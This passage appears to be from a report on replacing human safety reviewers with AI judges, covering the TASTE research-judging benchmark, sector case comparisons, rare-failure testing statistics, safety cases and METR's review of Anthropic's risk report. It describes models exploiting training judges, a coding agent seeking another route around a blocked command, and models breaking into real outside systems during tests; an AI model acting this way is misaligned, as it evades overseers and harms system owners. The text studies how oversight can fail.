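An alternative annotator test before training cannot detect the effect, because the model hasn't yet produced the answers that will exploit the judge. A company would have to repeat the comparison during training, on the model's latest answers, using human raters or a second judge whose scores aren't used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the independent scores level off, the company should stop training.

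### Judging safety research

AI judges may someday review research too. If AI systems carry out more safety research, someone will have to decide which of their proposals deserve staff and computing time, and a poor choice can waste months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose among proposals the way experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, a model has to pick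 the proposal that this researcher preferred.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Researchers, all judgements before discussion | 53% |
| Researchers, all judgements after discussion | 49% |
| Researchers, strongly confident judgements after discussion | 68% |
| Researchers, on the final benchmark | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, on the final benchmark | 60% |

The 77% is an estimate from 85 of the pairs, based on the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. It applies only to pairs that at least one person found clear. On ordinary pairs, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, so an AI that guessed would have matched them nearly as well as they matched each other. Agreement is therefore too weak a standard for deciding whether an AI can replace the reviewers of those proposals.

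The comparison also favoured people because they talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models did not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

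With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for Fable 5's result of 60%, and about 68% to 86% for the researchers' 77%. If we treat the two results as independent, the interval for the researchers' lead is about 4 to 30 points. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs.

Fable 5's lead over the other models is even less certain. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach about 60% nearly half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing, but both scores come from the same 92 pairs.

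One systematic weakness of Fable 5 was in comparing proposals that answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it better. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. With so few pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a team can find this kind of error by looking at where a judge fails, and can sometimes fix it by changing what the judge sees.

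TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used results as the standard. Models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict TASTE, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on. It does show that a low score for agreeing with experts doesn't imply low research ability in general.

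### Replacing one judge with a newer one

A company that uses an AI judge will want to upgrade it when a better model appears. In August 2026, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at general agent tasks, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which could have come from guessing. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so only a score below 40% would clearly suggest that the model tends to prefer what experts reject. Most of the differences between models are within the same range, so the results don't show that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are worse judges than the others. They do show that general ability is a poor guide to how well a model will judge research. A company that replaced Fable 5 with a newer, stronger model couldn't assume that the new judge matched the experts as well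 as the old one.

The company would have to test both judges on the same items, as makers of medical AI do with a new version, and 92 pairs would not be enough. If the old and new judges gave different verdicts on 40% of the pairs but were right equally often, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy would extend 13 points either way, so the company could not rule out that the new judge was 13 points worse. It would need about 1,250 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points. At TASTE's rate of 92 usable pairs from ten researchers, it would have to recruit well over a hundred researchers or accept labels on which people agree less.

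The order of the proposals can also affect a judge's verdict. In TASTE, swapping them changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. If a company tested a judge that way but then asked it only once per pair to save money, it would be using a less reliable judge than the one it had tested.

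## What the cases share and where the methods fail for learned reviewers

In eight of the nine cases, a machine takes over a check from people. In the ninth, medical devices, a retrained AI replaces its earlier version, but the manufacturer still has to show that no protection was lost. The first table lists what each substitute takes over and how it has been compared with what it replaced.

| Case | Safety function | What the substitute replaces | Baseline | Measure |
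|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | Catch code that breaks the coding standard | An engineer's reading of the code | The review as the procedure assumes it | Tests of each rule |
| Airliners | Check the other pilot and take over if needed | The second pilot during cruise (proposed) | Two pilots on duty throughout | Scenarios and simulator runs |
| Railroads | Find track defects before a derailment | One of two weekly visual inspections | Track condition before the change | Geometry defects per 100 miles |
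| Breast screening | Catch cancers the first radiologist misses | The second radiologist, for most mammograms | Two radiologists, in a randomised trial | Interval cancers and cancers found |
| Medical devices | Detect disease as well as before | The previous version of the AI | Original and latest versions | Misses and false alarms on a locked test set |
| Coding agents | Stop damaging or unwanted commands | The user's approval | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous commands blocked |
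| Software teams | Catch defects before the merge | A colleague's review | Bugs that past reviewers caught or missed | Known bugs found |
| Meta | Stop launches that endanger users | Staff review of routine launches | Earlier human reviews | None published |
| Model training | Mark down harmful answers | Human raters | Other raters | Mostly agreement |

The second table shows who supplied the evidence and what happens when the substitute fails or changes.

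| Case | Source of the evidence | Fallback | Rule for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | The developer, for the certification authority | People check what the tool cannot | Change-impact analysis, then retesting |
| Airliners | Aerospace centres working for EASA | Wake the resting pilot | None yet |
| Railroads | Railroads and their regulator | Two inspections a week if defects exceed a limit | Repeated runs must agree |
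| Breast screening | Swedish researchers | Two radiologists if the AI gives no score | None; researchers can rerun stored images |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, under a plan FDA approved | Keep the old version | Limits fixed in advance |
| Coding agents | Mainly Anthropic | Permission prompts after repeated blocks | None binding on the vendor |
| Software teams | Outside researchers | People review high-risk changes (proposed) | None in common use |
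| Meta | Meta, unpublished | Experts take the cases the system flags | An outside assessor must evaluate changed safeguards |
| Model training | AI companies and academics | None in common use | None in common use |

### How the cases differ

Breast screening is the only case in which a controlled comparison counted the harm itself. Railroads count geometry defects, software teams count reverts, and companies that train models count agreement with raters. These proxies are inexpensive and quick to measure, but each can look good while protection declines. Counting the harm directly avoids this problem but gives little information when the harm is rare. The Swedish trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women and still could not rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers.

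The Swedish mammography trial provides the best evidence of these cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it provides little evidence about an AI that reads alone. The avionics tool also leaves other reviews in place, and railroads keep one visual inspection a week. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, an approved command runs at once, and at Meta a routine launch may reach users without anyone outside the product team judging it. A full replacement needs stronger evidence because there may be no later reviewer to catch what it misses, but the evidence for these two cases is weaker than the trial's.

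One likely reason is that aircraft manufacturers, railroads and makers of medical devices had to persuade a regulator, while Anthropic, Meta and the software companies could make the switch without outside approval.

The cases also differ in how easily human reviewers could return. An airliner's resting pilot is a few metres from the controls, and a railroad that has just halved its inspections can restore them the following week. Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk and privacy teams, so it would have to hire people before it could restore full human review. Staff who remain can also lose their skills. Programmers who stop reading their colleagues' code will know less about it when a fallback rule requires them to start again, and none of the fallbacks in the table measures that loss.

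### Five assumptions that learned reviewers break

Qualification, change-impact analysis and statistical testing depend on assumptions that engineers can usually defend for a valve or a fixed piece of code, but five of these assumptions are doubtful for a learned component.

Before anyone can test a substitute, someone has to write down what the human reviewer did. Engineers did this for the coding standard, but nearly all of the coding agents' out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had stated. This problem will be common, because organisations tend to choose learned components for the judgements they could not reduce to rules.

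Change-impact analysis also assumes that engineers can trace what a change affects, which they can't do with a trained model. The update to Transpara, the AI in the Swedish trial, barely changed the share of interval cancers that received the highest risk score, but it changed which cancers received it. Nobody could have predicted which ones from a description of the update.

A test result is useful only if the test items resemble what the reviewer will review, and small differences can greatly affect a trained model's performance. For example, the best AI code reviewer found most of the known bugs in older projects, but models that judged AI-written code did little better than guessing. If the claim in the title of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) is correct, a company cannot even assume that a miss rate measured with one group of users will hold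 for another.

Engineers often rely on several safeguards in a row and multiply their failure rates as if each failed independently, which understates the risk when the safeguards tend to fail together. This danger is clearest in software teams, where similar models may now write and review the same code, and similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

Finally, the systems and people under review can adapt to a learned reviewer, unlike the pressure acting on a safety valve, so the miss rate will probably rise above the one measured before deployment. Training a model against a reviewer comes close to searching for the reviewer's weaknesses, as the chatbots optimised against small reward models showed. Adaptation can also happen without bad intent. A coding agent whose command is blocked looks for another route, and a product team may learn which answers on a questionnaire bring instant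 approval.

### Testing for very rare failures

Some misses are so harmful that even a 0.1% miss rate is unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful items, an organisation needs to test it on about 30,000 harmful items of the relevant kind without a single miss (the 3/*n* rule). If the reviewer misses one, the test needs about 47,000 items in total.

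If 1 in 100 items of ordinary traffic is harmful, finding 30,000 harmful items means determining whether each of 3 million items is harmful. If 40 of Meta's 1,800 monthly proposals carried a serious risk, collecting 30,000 risky proposals would take more than 60 years.

A reviewer that meets the target can also easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, the chance that it catches all 30,000 items is

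(1 − 1/20,000)^30,000 ≈ e^−1.5 ≈ 22%.

To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 134,000.

A language model could plant 30,000 errors overnight, but a perfect score on them would show a miss rate below about 0.01% only if each error were an independent chance to fail. Suppose the errors are variations on 30 basic mistakes, and the reviewer recognizes each mistake either in all its versions or in none. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score shows a miss rate below about 10%. The effective number of trials will usually lie somewhere between 30 and 30,000, and it is hard to say where.

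Safety engineers faced this problem long before they had to assess trained models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the necessary testing would take impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Likewise, a reviewer that has caught 30,000 harmful items in a row has about an even chance of missing at least one of the next 30,000.

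*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the argument to airliners. A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of an aircraft type, which means a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

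Testing two reviewers separately takes fewer items, but their miss rates can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. If each misses 1 in 100 harmful items, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000, and checking each reviewer's rate takes only 300 items. But if 1 harmful item in 500 is of a kind that neither model understands, the pair misses at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times the claimed rate. A test with 300 items would contain none of these items more than half the time. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. The only direct check is to test the pair together, which again takes 30,000 items.

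### How regulators approve aircraft anyway

To establish that flight software is safe, manufacturers test it, review the requirements, trace them to the code and analyse what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the review, tracing and analysis reduce the testing needed. If these make engineers 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours of testing without failure make another 10*n* hours without failure likely, under a cautious form of Bayesian reasoning (updating a prior belief with evidence).

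The manufacturer can also build up the evidence in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. Experience from that year then serves as evidence for flying a larger fleet the next year.

This reasoning assumes a good chance that the software has no dangerous faults. No one can assume this of a language model that has already missed errors in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI components may be ineligible for the method, because engineers do not understand them well enough to justify the initial confidence. An organisation that uses a learned reviewer may still expand its use in stages, but each stage can support only a slightly larger one, not one ten times as large.

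Frequent updates make even this slow approach difficult, because the count restarts whenever the model changes. Suppose a company can confirm 1,000 harmful cases a month from real use and replaces its model every six months. Each version collects 6,000 cases, which can show a miss rate below 1 in 2,000 at best. After ten years, the company would have 120,000 cases, but no single version would have enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. It could rerun stored cases on each new model, but as with the locked test sets for medical devices, those cases become less reliable the more often developers test against them.

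### Counting the old system's record

Discarding the entire record at every update seems excessive, since a new version usually has much in common with the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious method that combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement.

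A simplified calculation shows how partial confidence can help. Suppose the old reviewer caught all 30,000 harmful items it saw, so the assessor is 95% sure that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that the new reviewer is no worse than the old one. In the least favourable case, these two beliefs are never both wrong, so the chance that one of them is wrong is 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new reviewer's miss rate is also below 1 in 10,000, before testing it on any items.

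Getting back to 95% requires more testing, and the amount depends on how often a bad update would miss harmful items. If the new reviewer either meets the limit or misses 1 in 1,000, about 1,350 harmful items without a miss are enough, compared with the original 30,000, because a reviewer that bad would probably have missed one by then. If a bad update might miss only 1 in 5,000, the number rises to about 12,000, because smaller losses are harder to detect.

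Littlewood and colleagues warn against a tempting shortcut. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might start from the old system's range of likely failure rates and then update it with the new system's test results. This sounds cautious but gives optimistic answers. The following example has two equally likely possibilities:

| | Old reviewer's miss rate | New reviewer's miss rate |
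|---|---|---|
| If the design is weak | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| If the design is strong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The new reviewer is at least as good in both rows, and it catches 10,000 harmful items without a miss. An assessor who uses the old reviewer's figures will conclude that the design is almost certainly strong, because a reviewer that misses 1 in 1,000 would have failed about ten times. The assessor will then expect a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000. But the new reviewer would have a fair chance of passing even with the weak design, because the improvement removed the large failures that a test would have exposed and left smaller ones that a test probably won't expose. With the correct figures, the design still has a 29% chance of being weak, and the expected miss rate is about 1 in 28,000. Using the old figures makes the reviewer look more than three times as safe as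 it is.

The method is sound, but it needs a basis for the 90% confidence. With conventional software, engineers may know that a new version corrects one fault and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. The supplier of a retrained model can rarely make a comparable claim. General progress in models is a poor substitute for that knowledge, since some of the strongest models of August 2026 scored near chance at judging safety research, and a stronger model in Claude Code's checker refused to answer 197 requests.

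A supplier's history might provide better grounds. If ten earlier updates had all proved no worse than the versions they replaced, Laplace's rule of succession would give an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next one would also be no worse. But somebody would have had to test each of those ten updates thoroughly, and the next one might differ more from its predecessor than any of them did.

The substitute must be no worse than the old system on the most serious items as well as on average. When the old system is a person, there may be no record of past performance to reuse. Meta, for example, has reviewed products for years without publishing how many risks its staff missed.

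### Safety cases for replacements

Recent work on AI safety cases tries to organise this kind of argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. One building block, substitution, turns a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object. For example, "inspectors find washed-out ballast before a derailment" could become "the camera system finds washed-out ballast before a derailment". This step is valid only if a side claim justifies the equivalence. When AI replaces a human reviewer, nearly all the difficulty lies in this side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues note that people often leave side claims out of summaries for brevity.

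Engineers following the templates also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For the camera system, one defeater might be that all the test photographs show dry track. Listing these doubts makes them harder to hide but doesn't resolve them.

The 2026 templates by Lee and colleagues include comparative arguments, in which an AI counts as safe enough if it is no worse than a baseline. Lee and colleagues observe that the baseline is often a human process or an automated system that nobody formally certified, so a complete safety case also needs evidence that the baseline was acceptable. The templates also include a pattern for updates, but they cannot oblige a supplier to announce updates.

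*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations that partly automated risky tasks have usually counted on human oversight as a central safeguard, so handing the task to an AI removes something the rest of the safety argument relied on. Its broader safety case links arguments about ethics, the wider system, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model.

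For an AI that read low-risk mammograms alone, the argument about the model would cover its test data and miss rate. The argument about the system would have to cover who now responds when a woman reports a lump, and the ethical argument would include whether some groups of women lose more protection than others. This structure is better than comparing reading accuracy alone. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Organisations adopt them mostly because they seem reasonable.

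Bloomfield and Rushby prefer not to have to trust the learned component, so they recommend surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can fully understand and that stop it from doing harm. This works well for an AI that acts, but a reviewer is itself a guard. Replacing a person with a trained model puts a component that nobody fully understands where this approach calls for the simplest one. Some cases do have a simpler guard behind the model. In Claude Code, a user's written deny rule applies regardless of the classifier's output. But no simple rule can recognise a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards that must perceive the world may need machine learning too.

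### What METR could see

A safety case is also only as convincing as the evidence its readers can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument relies partly on automated monitoring of the models' work inside the company and on classifiers that block dangerous actions. It also uses experience with earlier models, since replaced, as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that nobody has detected. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is a good reason to give the earlier models' record limited weight.

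METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October, using the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

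Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the automated monitoring too much. Because the low risk depended mainly on limited capability, METR's agreement provides little reassurance about a more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not inspect the monitoring directly. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

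METR had much more access for two further publications in November, about how far AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public could see less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

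*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how the public and private versions of the risk report differ. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. The two statements are compatible, but only the private one shows how close the company was to the threshold.

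Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose something internal checks missed. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

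Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider coverage is reassuring, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the search, because four successes out of four are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 53%.
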